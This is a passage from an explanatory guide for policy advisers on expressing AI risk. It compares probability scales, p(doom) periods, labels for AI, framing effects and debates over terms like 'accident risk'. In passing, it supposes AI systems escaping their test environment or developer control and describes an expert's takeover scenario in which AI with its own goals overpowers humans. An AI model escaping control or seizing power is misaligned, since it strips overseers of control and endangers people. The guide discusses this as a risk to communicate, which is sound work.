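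Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, responded with a scale of five phrases, from "almost certain" (about 93%) to "almost certainly not" (about 7%). They reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and they banned modifiers such as "serious" or "distinct". Their colleagues never fully adopted the scale.

### How readers interpret "very likely"

Psychologists have since tested how readers interpret such words in reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The IPCC gives each of its likelihood words an official range. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences based on an IPCC report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their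 best estimate of the probability the report's authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest probabilities they could have meant.

There were four groups. One saw only the words, and another could also open the IPCC's table of official ranges at any time. The other two saw a numerical range beside each word, either the official range or a narrower one within it. This table combines the groups in pairs:

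| Phrase | Official range | Median estimate, no number in the sentence | Median estimate, number beside the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers, the median volunteer treated "unlikely" and "very unlikely" as the same. A quarter of the volunteers put "very likely" below 70%, which the IPCC almost certainly did not intend. Printing the official range beside the word cut the share of estimates outside that range from 53% to 41%. That helped, but many volunteers still gave an estimate outside the range printed in front of them.

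A separate table of definitions helped much less. Among people who saw only the words, 6% of the ranges they gave for these four phrases fell entirely within the official ranges, compared with 13.5% among people who could open the table. A glossary at the back of a briefing therefore helps only a little, even when readers know it is there.

A later study repeated the test in 25 samples and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports that people in every sample read the words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Most people took "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to a summary from Fordham University, where Budescu works. For the most extreme words, adding numbers roughly doubled the share of readings that matched the official range, from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely" and from 19% to about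 37% for "very likely". Translation adds to the problem. *Lost in translation?* found that Chinese readers' interpretations differed much more from the IPCC's meanings than British readers' did.

The participants were members of the public, and officials who work with a scale every day may do better. The 2009 experiment also had no group that saw only numbers, so it can't show whether words add anything to numbers. Budescu and colleagues recommend using both, partly because some readers prefer words and others prefer numbers.

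### Three official scales

Governments and scientific bodies have tried to solve the problem by fixing what each word means. The American scale is in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) that analysts know as ICD 203. The British "probability yardstick" is in the government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The IPCC's scale is in Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues' *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (2010).

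| IPCC | US intelligence | UK intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain: 99–100% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% to under 100% |
| Very likely: 90–100% | Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% |
| Likely: 66–100% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 55–75% |
| About as likely as not: 33–66% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to under 50% |
| Unlikely: 0–33% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% |
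| Very unlikely: 0–10% | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0% to 5% |

The same word can cover different ranges of probability. "Unlikely" goes up to 45% on the US intelligence scale but only to 33% on the IPCC's. An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" on the US scale, "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's and a "realistic possibility" on the British intelligence scale. A 60% chance is "likely" on the US and British scales but not on the IPCC's.

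An official in London who knows the yardstick may take "realistic possibility" to mean a chance of 40% or more, even though it sounds like a mild phrase for something worth thinking about. An adviser who has a 5% risk in mind should therefore avoid it. The phrase also breaks Kent's rule against modifying "possible".

*Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) notes that scales matching words such as "likely" to ranges of probability vary greatly, and that researchers have tested only a few. Ranges based on how people already use the words work better. When Budescu and his co-workers derived ranges from American readers' answers and applied them to British and Australian readers, about 40% of those readers' interpretations matched the ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's ranges.

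The official systems also separate likelihood from confidence, which is a judgement about how good the evidence is. We can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Someone might also give a new AI model a 50% chance of escaping its test environment, but with very low confidence, because the estimate rests on a few incidents. The two are easy to confuse in speech, since "we have high confidence that it could happen" may sound like "it will probably happen". The American directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

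Even trained analysts struggle with these rules. National Intelligence University researchers found the confidence rule hard to apply because the directive never defined its confidence levels. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst recalled that only a tiny share of the thousands of assessments he had written and edited used the official scale. He proposed replacing its seven steps with four. An adviser therefore can't assume that an official who says "likely" is using a defined scale.

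### The case against numbers

If readers misunderstand the words, an adviser could give a number instead. The British government avoids this in its intelligence assessments because most of the judgements do not rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would look more precise than the judgement behind it. The objection is stronger for AI takeover, which has never happened, so nobody can estimate its probability from past cases as an insurer does for house fires.

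Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called "poets" in contrast to "mathematicians" like himself, raised a broader version of this objection. One accused him of giving language a "bogus precision". Kent admitted they had a point about readers, since many people take only a general impression from a report, however carefully the writer chose the odds.

People also tend to repeat numbers without their caveats. Kent's office once had to produce tables on how a foreign power might divide up a stockpile of nuclear material that did not yet exist. The staff feared someone would separate the tables from the accompanying warnings, so they printed another warning in red across the tables.

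A vague word hides an estimate from the reader without making it any less uncertain. The board members who agreed on "serious possibility" had probabilities in mind ranging from 20% to 80%, and a number would have exposed the disagreement before the estimate reached the State Department. Writers can avoid false precision by giving a range. "Between 5% and 20%" is less precise than "12%" but still much clearer than "a real risk". In the 2009 experiment, people who saw narrower ranges beside the words gave narrower ranges themselves, so readers notice how precise a range is.

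Sometimes an adviser knows too little to give even a range honestly. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell IPCC authors in that case to describe the evidence ("limited", "medium" or "robust") and how far experts agree, and to give no probability. They also warn against using "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know". The same warning applies to "fifty-fifty" in conversation. But Kent observed that officials who hear "we cannot estimate this" tend to ask what the analysts are paid for. A minister deciding whether to spend money on a danger has to assume some likelihood, and will have to guess it if the adviser doesn't give one. A wide range with an honest account of where it came from is usually more useful than no number.

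### "P(doom)"

People who work on AI risk often ask each other for their "p(doom)", a half-joking term for the probability (written "p" in mathematics) that AI will lead to catastrophe. The term doesn't specify what counts as doom, by when, or on what assumptions, so the answers are less exact than they look. One person may mean human extinction by 2100, and another may mean that people permanently lose power over their future, at any date, if governments do nothing. These two people could answer 5% and 30% without disagreeing.

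The period matters more than many listeners realise. Suppose a specialist puts the chance of some disaster at 10% over ten years and thinks the risk is the same every year. The chance of avoiding it for ten years is 90%, so the chance of avoiding it in any one year is the tenth root of 0.90:

1 − 0.90^(1/10) = 1 − 0.9895 = 0.0105, or about 1.05% a year.

Another specialist could also truthfully say "10%" but mean 10% in each year. The chance of avoiding the disaster for ten years would then be 0.90^10, or about 35%, so the chance that it happens within the decade would be about 65%.

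Officials may also want to compare an AI risk with others they manage. According to the UK Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, Britain's risk register estimates the likelihood of a specific worst-case scenario over five years for accidents and natural hazards, and over two years for malicious attacks. If the yearly risk is constant, a 10% risk over ten years is equivalent to about 5.1% over five years or 2.1% over two. Comparing the ten-year figure directly with the register's five-year figures would make the AI risk look about twice as large as it should.

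Assuming a constant risk is convenient but seldom suits AI, because the systems keep changing. If the same 10% risk falls entirely in the last three years of the decade, the yearly risk is zero for seven years and then about 3.5%. A minister would have time to prepare in that case, but not if the danger were already present, so the adviser should explain how the risk is spread over time.

### "A high risk of an AI takeover"

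On 9 November 2026 Paul Christiano, whose definition of "slow takeoff" caused so much confusion, began a public lecture in Toronto with what he called his most important sentence. He thought there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, an article for Forbes Australia, quoted the sentence without the explanation that followed it. A legislator who read it there would still have to ask several questions. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quoted more of the lecture, which answers some of them:

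- **What counts as a takeover?** AI systems with goals of their own would be in charge of events on Earth, as humans are now. Anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.
- **How high is "high"?** Christiano found this hard to say, but offered "something like a coin flip".
- **On what condition?** The coin flip assumes that AI development continues as fast as possible. He hoped that governments would slow it down, which would lower the risk, but he thought it would remain exceptionally high even then.
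- **When in the three years?** Much of the risk comes later, but he saw "meaningful risk" in the next six to twelve months.
- **Would people die?** He thought it reasonably likely that many would, during the takeover or soon after. But his definition doesn't require any deaths.

The listener should also ask what the estimate is based on, how many other experts share it, and which measures would reduce the risk most. "High risk" is not a term on any of the three official scales. A 50% chance is a "roughly even chance" on the American scale, but the British scale has no phrase for exactly 50%, which falls in a gap between "realistic possibility" and "likely".

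Christiano also told the audience that the most likely cause of death for most people in the room was an AI accident. Listeners could easily mistake "most likely" for "more likely than not". It means that an AI accident is more likely than any other single cause, but when there are many possible causes, the probability of the most likely one can still be well under 50%.

A week later Christiano gave more figures in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. With the figure from the lecture, there are now four:

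| Event | Period | Condition | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | three years | development as fast as possible | "something like a coin flip" |
| AI takeover | one year | none stated | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| AI takeover | one year | developers take no precautions that slow them much | significantly more than 10% |
| Superintelligence exists | one year | current path, with no slowdown | perhaps one in three |

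A journalist could present any of these as Christiano's p(doom), but none of them is the probability of human extinction. They also don't contradict each other. A 50% chance over three years is about 21% a year if the risk is constant, which is consistent with "significantly more than 10%" for one year at full speed. A reader who compared the 50% and 10% figures might think Christiano had become much less worried within a week, when he had changed the period and the condition.

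News reports also made the one-year figure more exact. Christiano's phrase, "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", describes a rough size, and someone whose estimate was 6% could say it sincerely. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, gave a single figure instead. It also identified Christiano by his seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board, although Constantin reported in the article that he had stressed he was speaking as a private citizen. An official who saw only the headline might think OpenAI had issued the estimate.

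Translating the 10% back into official language would create the opposite problem. A 10% chance is "highly unlikely" on the British yardstick and "very unlikely" on the American scale. Both are correct, but a minister who hears that an AI takeover next year is "highly unlikely" will probably turn to something else, even though few governments would accept a one-in-ten chance of losing power to machines. Kent noticed that calling a 30% chance of something important "improbable" similarly makes it sound much less serious than it is. For severe dangers with fairly low probabilities, the number should come first, and the word is often better left out.

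Separating the steps that lead to the danger also helps. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to consider judging a cause and its effect separately when one depends on the other. Suppose a takeover within a year would require superintelligence, the chance of superintelligence in that time is one in three, and the chance of a takeover is at least 10%. The chance of a takeover once superintelligence exists must then be at least 30%. A sceptical official can now say which part seems wrong. Someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away and someone who thinks it would be easy to control would both reject the 10%, but they would need different evidence.

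### How the International AI Safety Report expresses likelihood

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is the nearest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment, and governments are likely to treat it as the neutral source. Its executive summary separates risks already causing documented harm from others that "remain more uncertain but could be severe if they materialise". The report cautions that experts' views vary widely on how likely loss of control is (Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*). It calls the overall trajectory of general-purpose AI "deeply uncertain" (Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026)) and describes different possible paths to 2030, including one where progress slows or levels off (the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026*).

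These statements describe how much experts know and how far they agree, without giving a probability. They are closer to the IPCC's terms for evidence and agreement than to its likelihood scale. That is defensible because more than 100 experts helped to prepare the report, and a single figure for loss of control would have hidden their disagreement. But readers can easily mistake "more uncertain" for "less likely", and Somerville and Hassol warned that the public often hears "uncertainty" as ignorance. An official who asks whether loss of control is likely needs to hear that experts disagree widely, and ideally how far apart their estimates are.

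A briefing can do this in a few sentences. The figures in this example are invented:

"If companies keep their current security practices, we estimate a 5% to 20% chance that before the end of 2028 an AI system will escape its developer's control for more than a week. The evidence is limited. The eight experts we asked gave figures from 1% to 40%."

The first sentence contains the event, period and condition. It leaves out the quality of the evidence, as the American directive requires. A minister could ask how better security would change the estimate, or why one expert said 1%. In January 2029 anyone could check whether such an escape had happened, though a single outcome wouldn't show whether 5% to 20% had been a good estimate.

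## How much a change of wording changes people's views

Budescu and colleagues found that printing a number beside a phrase such as "very unlikely" brings readers much closer to its intended meaning. Studies usually find that a better term has a much smaller effect on what people think or are willing to do, though advisers often hope it will change a minister's position on AI.

### One system under ten names

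*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct test of labels for AI. It covers software that makes decisions about people or helps staff to make them. Journalists and officials call such software by many names. In the first of two experiments, 397 people recruited online, most of them in Britain, each saw one of ten terms, such as "artificial intelligence", "algorithm" or "robot". Told nothing else about the system, they rated its properties from 1 to 5.

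| Property | Variation in answers explained by the term | How "artificial intelligence" compared |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 44% | Much less familiar than "computer" or "computer program" |
| Tangibility | 36% | Less tangible than "computer" or "robot" |
| Competence | 18% | More capable than "algorithm", "automated system" or "machine learning" |
| Controllability | 14% | Harder to control than "computer", "computer program" or "robot" |
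| Human-likeness | 14% | More human than most of the other terms |
| Complexity | 11% | More complex than "computer" or "automated system" |

The largest effects are the least surprising, because people use computers every day and can touch them. The ratings of control matter more for policy, because a legislator who hears "artificial intelligence" may picture something more human and harder to control than one who hears "computer program", even if both are discussing the same benefits software.

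In an experiment by Langer and colleagues, the term used for a system had no significant effect on how well people thought it would work. Participants compared the system with a human on thirteen tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. The average scores for the ten terms differed by at most 0.18 of a point on a five-point scale, while the scores for the thirteen tasks differed by up to 1.84 points. The experiment could have missed a modest effect, because each comparison with "artificial intelligence" had a margin of error of about a quarter of a point. Langer and colleagues also suspected that comparing the system with a human made people treat every term as "not a human".

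The second experiment put the terms into a story. Its 622 participants read about an employee called Chris. In one version, a system chose which machine part Chris should check. In the other, it evaluated his performance by analysing his calls with customers. The story used one of six terms for the system or had a human manager make the decision. This table shows the range of average scores across the terms, on scales from 1 to 7:

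| Task | Fairness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating Chris's performance | 3.00 to 4.05 | 2.48 to 3.67 |
| Assigning Chris a part to check | 5.56 to 5.91 | 4.60 to 5.28 |

Overall, people thought an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" was fairer than "artificial intelligence", and they trusted those two and a "robot" more than "artificial intelligence". The one-point gap in the first row is not small, but chance has probably widened it, because it separates the highest and lowest of several averages, each based on fewer than 50 people. No term was best for every task. "Sophisticated statistical model" scored highest for evaluating staff and lowest for assigning work. The choice of term had no effect on a seven-question measure of whether people thought the procedure was just.

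The system's task affected ratings more than its name did. Even the lowest-rated term for a system that assigned work scored 1.5 points higher on fairness than the highest-rated term for one that evaluated staff. An adviser who wants an official to judge a system sensibly should therefore explain what it does before worrying about what to call it.

The second experiment also repeated part of an earlier study by Lee, in which people trusted an algorithm to assign work about as much as they trusted a human manager. Langer and colleagues found significantly less trust in the system than in the manager for four of the six terms, but not for "computer program" or "robot". They concluded that the choice of term could determine whether a study confirms Lee's result. But one of the four terms was "algorithm", the word Lee had used, so something other than wording must explain why their result for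 that term differed from Lee's.

These experiments probably overstate how much a label affects people's views in a briefing. Participants had almost no other information, and Langer and colleagues expect the effect to weaken when people also learn, for example, how accurate a system was in tests. They also excluded people who couldn't remember which term they had read, who were probably the least influenced by it. Still, other research also suggests that labels matter. *Effect of wordings on public perception toward Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment with 552 participants, found that the terms people read affected their anxiety about AI.

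### Definitions of AI and single sentences about it

A definition can change people's views more than a label does, sometimes in a direction the speaker would not want. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide from an American communication research group, recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data. The institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a pilot with 250 people, who answered nine questions about AI before and after reading one of five versions of this definition. Their answers improved on average, though only 21% said their understanding had changed. Everyone in the pilot read a definition, so some of the improvement may have come from answering the same questions twice.

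FrameWorks then ran three larger experiments with 7,867 US adults between July 2022 and March 2023, each with a control group that read no message. The definition alone didn't seem enough to convince people that AI can be biased. Explaining how biased data leads to biased results worked better. With about 220 people for each message, the experiments could reliably detect only moderate or larger effects, so a message that appeared to fail may still have had a small effect.

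In interviews and focus groups, the researchers also told people that AI has no awareness or consciousness. This seemed to reassure some participants who had argued that AI could one day take over human societies. FrameWorks Institute counts this as a success because it wants to draw attention to bias and to the people who design and use AI. But a minister who was reassured in this way would have misunderstood a briefing on loss of control, because neither the passive nor the active form described in the International AI Safety Report requires a conscious machine. The definition also leaves out what AI agents do after they find a pattern, such as sending messages or deleting files. Even a true definition can therefore influence how people see the issue, so it needs the same check as a label.

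When a survey leaves terms undefined, the choice of term can change the answers. Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* reports how soon US adults expected three kinds of AI when they were given no definitions. The median answer was two years for AGI and five years for both "human-level AI" and superintelligence. Many specialists use "AGI" and "human-level AI" for nearly the same thing, so an official's choice between them would shift the public's median estimate by three years.

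A single sentence about AI's effects does little to change people's overall support for it. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues gave some Americans a sentence about AI solving the world's problems and others a sentence about AI disrupting lives and possibly ending humanity. Support for developing AI was 59% after the hopeful sentence, 55% after the frightening one, and 58% among people who read neither. Pictures of menacing film robots had no effect by themselves, but they changed the effect of the sentences.

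More recently, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on different themes with 1,063 respondents and found that existential risk was the weakest theme. These messages differed in subject, not only in wording, so the result is little evidence of how people would respond to two names for the same thing.

### "Global warming" and "climate change"

The best-known comparison of two labels for one problem comes from climate research. In 2011 Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz reported an experiment with 2,267 Americans. They asked some participants whether they thought "global warming" had been happening, and asked the others the same question about "climate change".

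| Group | "Global warming" is happening | "Climate change" is happening | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 67.7% | 74.0% | 6.3 points |
| Republicans | 44.0% | 60.2% | 16.2 points |
| Democrats | 86.9% | 86.4% | −0.5 points |

The change in wording made almost no difference to Democrats' answers but a large difference to Republicans'. A survey that used "global warming" would therefore have found the parties about 43 points apart, while one that used "climate change" would have found them about 26 points apart.

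Some of this difference may come from the rest of the question's wording rather than the label. The first question described the world's temperature as going up, and the second described it as changing. Someone who believed that temperatures rise and fall naturally could say yes to the second question and no to the first without contradicting themselves.

But Villar and Krosnick, also in 2011, asked Americans how serious the problem was and found no overall difference between the labels "climate change" and "global warming". Republicans rated the problem as more serious when it was called "climate change", and Democrats when it was called "global warming", so the two effects roughly cancelled out. A term for AI risk could divide people in the same way if one party adopted it. An adviser who tested it on staff from both parties might see no overall effect, even though it was winning over one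 party's staff and putting off the other's.

### Whether definitions make jargon harmless

Shulman, Dixon, Bullock and Colón Amill tested the effect of jargon on 650 American adults in a study published in 2020. Participants read short passages about self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue, written in either everyday words or specialist terms. Some of those who got the specialist version could move the mouse over a term to see its definition.

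People who read the jargon found the text harder to process, reported less interest in science and felt they understood less about it. Supplying definitions did not remove these effects. In a related 2019 paper, Bullock and the same colleagues reported that readers who struggled with jargon were more resistant to the message, saw the technologies as riskier and supported them less. Jargon may still be a poor way to persuade officials to take AI risk seriously, because the readers who saw more risk were also less willing to accept what they were reading.

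A short definition beside a term can tell a minister what "scalable oversight" means and still leave the sentence tiring to read. If an ordinary phrase such as "supervising AI that is more capable than we are" will do, replacing the term is better than explaining it. The readers in these studies were members of the public, but an official who handles technical papers every week may be less easily discouraged.

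### Framing effects in politics

Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments on political framing. On average, frames had medium-sized effects on people's attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on their behaviour. Effects were also small in more realistic studies, where people met competing frames.

"Medium" and "small" have conventional meanings here. Researchers often divide the difference between two groups' average answers by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. A result of about 0.5 is medium, and about 0.2 is small. Suppose that half of a group supports a bill and that strength of support follows a bell-shaped curve. A medium effect would raise support to about 69%, and a small one to about 58%.

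The same conversion makes it possible to compare some of the earlier results, though only roughly:

| Comparison | Support or agreement | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Frightening or hopeful sentence about AI | 55% or 59% | 0.10 |
| "Global warming" or "climate change", all respondents | 67.7% or 74.0% | 0.18 |
| "Global warming" or "climate change", Republicans | 44.0% or 60.2% | 0.41 |

By this measure, Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem has an effect of about 1.4, which makes it a poor guide to how much rewording can usually change people's views. Participants had no earlier opinion about the invented disease, and nobody argued for the other description.

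In real politics, people usually hear an issue framed in competing ways. Chong and Druckman tested how this affects opinion in experiments published in 2007, on issues such as whether to let a hate group hold a rally. One frame stressed free speech and another stressed public safety. A strong frame moved people's opinions when it was the only one they heard. When they heard strong frames on both sides, the effects tended to offset each other and opinions ended up somewhere in between. A strong argument also influenced people more than a weak one, even when they heard the weak one more often.

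In a later study (2010), Chong and Druckman separated the competing messages by days or weeks. Most people then gave more weight to the latest message because the effect of the earlier one had faded. So if an adviser's briefing persuades a minister on Monday, a company's briefing on Friday may undo it. A clear estimate or a good example that the minister can still repeat on Friday may be more useful than an alarming term.

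People's existing loyalties also limit the effect of framing. *Framing Effects* summarises an experiment that Bechtel and colleagues ran during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration and published in 2015. Voters fell back on their party attachments whichever side the arguments supported. Most people have weaker loyalties on AI, so frames may move them more for now. But an official whose party has taken a position on AI regulation may respond like the Swiss voters.

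Changing the idea behind a message affects people's views more than changing its words, at least with metaphors. Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, combined experiments with 34,783 participants. Some experiments tested metaphorical words, such as a currency "under fire", and others tested metaphors that organised a whole message, such as a news story that treats an election as a military campaign and concentrates on the candidates' tactics. Both kinds changed beliefs and attitudes compared with messages without a metaphor, but the whole-message metaphors had larger effects. Deleting the word "race" from a speech about AI and China may therefore achieve little if every paragraph is still about who is ahead.

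### Whether politicians are harder to sway

Almost all of this evidence comes from studies of the public. Legislators have more experience with political arguments and have staff to check them, so wording might influence them less.

Politicians may know more about policy than ordinary citizens, but the available experiments give little sign that this protects them from equivalence framing. Sheffer and colleagues (2018) gave decision problems to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared their answers with those of ordinary citizens. The politicians' choices about risk depended strongly on how the researchers framed the options. They were also more inclined than citizens to persist with a failing project because of what they had already spent on it.

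In a field experiment published in 2023, Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to email 7,355 US state legislators about AI policy. Some messages told a story about AI, some gave expert information, and others were more general. The experiment measured whether legislators engaged with the material, for example by clicking on a link. Legislators engaged with stories about as much as with expert information, and more with either than with the general message.

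Neither anecdotes nor statistics had a clear advantage with legislators. However, the experiment measured clicks, which show interest rather than agreement and may have come from staff. It also compared kinds of content rather than wordings. Neither study tested two labels for the same AI risk on politicians, so any estimate of how much a label affects legislators is still a guess based on the public's reactions.

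### An hour of argument at Harvard

Another way to judge a label's effect is to compare it with the effect of a full argument. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a public talk of about 13 minutes at Harvard, based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

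In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked audience members before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose responses could be matched, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% gave the same answer both times.

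| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The last row describes only two experts who changed their minds. The clearer result is that newcomers changed their views much more than people who already knew the arguments. A first briefing for a new minister may therefore matter more than a fifth briefing for a committee chair.

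The survey had no comparison group of people who didn't attend the talk, so it can't show how much of the change the arguments caused. Some people may have raised their estimates because they had just spent an hour with a speaker who expected them to. Forty people answered only the first survey, and those who left unconvinced may be among them. Each answer option covered a wide range, so a move from 59% to 61% would have counted as a rise of 20 points, while a move from 41% to 59% would have counted as no change. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title and started with very high estimates.

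The figures for the Harvard talk and for "global warming" versus "climate change" are both about six points, but they measure different things. At Harvard, the average estimate of a probability rose by about six points, while in the climate experiment about six more people in every hundred agreed that something was happening. The results therefore don't show that a label is as powerful as an hour's argument. A new label alone will probably change few answers, since a committed speaker with an hour to explain the case left most of the audience's answers unchanged.

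### Whether the disagreement is about words

Better terms could still have a large effect if people disagreed about AI risk mainly because they misunderstood one another. Koçak, Puranam and Truong looked for the sources of disagreement in *Why They Disagree* (2026). The September 2026 revision covers 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews with scientists, executives and other public figures.

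Koçak and colleagues used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises and compare optimists with pessimists. If two premises conflicted, the models classified the conflict and checked whether it would disappear once the pair had settled some other disagreement. The conflicts that would remain are root disagreements. For existential risk, they were divided as follows, averaged over pairs of arguments:

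| Kind of disagreement | Share | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | How one thing leads to another |
| Forecast | 25.7% | What will happen |
| Factual | 19.0% | What is true now |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | What is desirable |
| Definitional | about 4% | What a term means or what counts as an example |

The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy are typical in that they could easily agree on a definition of "superintelligence" and still disagree about the risk. Both think that human extinction would be unacceptable. But LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and thinks that well-behaved systems can counter dangerous ones, while Yampolskiy thinks that nobody can guarantee permanent control over a system that keeps modifying itself, and that there may be no second chance after a failure.

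Definitions matter more in some other debates about AI. When guests discussed AI companions, they often differed over what counts as a genuine human connection. In about three quarters of the pairs on that topic, the optimist's conclusion did not directly contradict the pessimist's. The same was true of only 18% of the pairs on existential risk, so most of those opponents really disagreed.

The 4% may be too low for ordinary policy discussions. Podcast guests have hours to explain what they mean, while a minister may get only one page. The method also looks for incompatible claims about the same proposition, so if one guest predicts "AGI" by 2030 and another denies it, the models might record a difference in forecasts even if the two have different systems in mind. The models also had to infer the 39.7% of definitional premises that speakers left unstated. Two human reviewers checked 200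 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but that doesn't establish how well the models classified the disagreements.

Still, the result agrees with a separate project in which opposing experts spent months discussing AI risk. They too differed mainly over causes and forecasts, and their views barely converged. Others may be unconcerned because they have never encountered the arguments, as Field suggested on thin evidence. A clearer term would help these people only if it came with the arguments.

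### What size of effect to expect

It is reasonable to assume that changing only the label will lead between zero and six more people in every hundred to agree with a claim about AI or support a policy. On a committee of 20 legislators, that is about one member at most. If a term has become associated with one party, the effect on that party's opponents could be two or three times as large, as with "global warming" among Republicans. The effect will probably shrink once people have heard the other side, and there is little reason to expect it to change how they act.

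These figures are extrapolations from the public to legislators, and partly from climate to AI, so they could be too high or too low. The effects are also too small for most advisers to measure. A researcher would need about 800 people in each of two groups to reliably detect a rise from 68% to 74%. An adviser who tries two terms on ten colleagues each would learn almost nothing about which is more persuasive.

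Asking ten colleagues what a term means is enough to reveal a serious misreading. If four of them think a "slow takeoff" means they have decades to prepare, the term has failed, regardless of how it affects their opinions. A minister who reads the term correctly may be less worried or less inclined to support the adviser's preferred policy, but will at least be deciding about the risk the adviser described.

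## Whether to use softer or blunter terms

An adviser who believes that AI could kill everyone has to decide whether to say so. Softer terms may keep an official listening, but blunter ones make it harder to underestimate the danger. The usual labels differ both in strength and in the events they cover. The entries in the third column are guesses.

| Label | What it covers | What an official may hear |
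|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Every human dies | A film plot, or a claim that needs very strong proof |
| Existential risk | Extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its future | Philosophy, or a threat to a company's survival |
| Catastrophic risk | Any very large disaster; in California's law, one above a fixed number of casualties or amount of damage | A flood or a banking crisis |
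| Accident | Harm that nobody intended | A car crash |
| Present harms | Damage that AI already does, such as biased decisions and fake intimate images | The whole subject |

A term's meaning should come before its tone. The AI takeover that Christiano warned about could happen without anyone dying, so "extinction" would be wrong. "Catastrophic risk" could lead officials to group it with train crashes. "Existential risk" fits, but an official who doesn't know the term can't tell what might stop existing. "People could permanently lose power to AI systems" is as blunt as any of these terms and doesn't need a definition.

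### The proposal to say "accident"

Some specialists want a milder term that is also more informative. *Proposal*, a LessWrong post from about May 2023, suggests calling the danger from unaligned AI an "accident risk", in the sense of an industrial accident. The term would be used alongside "existential risk". People who hear that AI could kill everyone often assume that somebody would use it to do so, and the new term is meant to correct that mistake.

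The post makes its case with two invented conversations. In the first, the speaker says "existential risk", and the listener keeps asking whether this means misuse. The speaker compares it to the old fear that a nuclear explosion would set the atmosphere on fire, then explains instrumental convergence, but the listener is still lost. In the second, the speaker says "accident risk", and the listener immediately thinks of a car crash or an industrial accident. The listener asks about laboratory testing, learns that the damage could spread far beyond the laboratory, and moves on to nuclear tests and biological hazards. The writer puts the chance that the listener will look into the subject at 10% after the first conversation and 30% after the second, but made up both figures.

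A factory owner with dangerous machinery can't skip safety rules by pointing to a brilliant engineer, good intentions or competition from China, and the writer thinks AI developers shouldn't be able to either. The word "accident" also avoids suggesting that the machine has human motives.

A broader version of the idea would use "AI accident" for everything from a driverless car crash to human extinction. People who doubt the largest disasters could then agree that the small ones matter, and argue only about how large an accident could become. This could also make the subject easier to raise in a government department, where a junior official may not want to be the first to mention extinction.

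### Objections to "accident"

The listener in the second conversation first pictures a car crash, and the speaker has to correct the scale twice. In a real meeting, an official may not ask the questions that allow those corrections. Policymakers may also have already met the term "AI accident" in its ordinary sense. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warned them about failures of machine learning in cars, planes, financial markets, power plants, hospitals and weapons. An official who remembers that brief already has a sensible meaning for the term that doesn't include a takeover.

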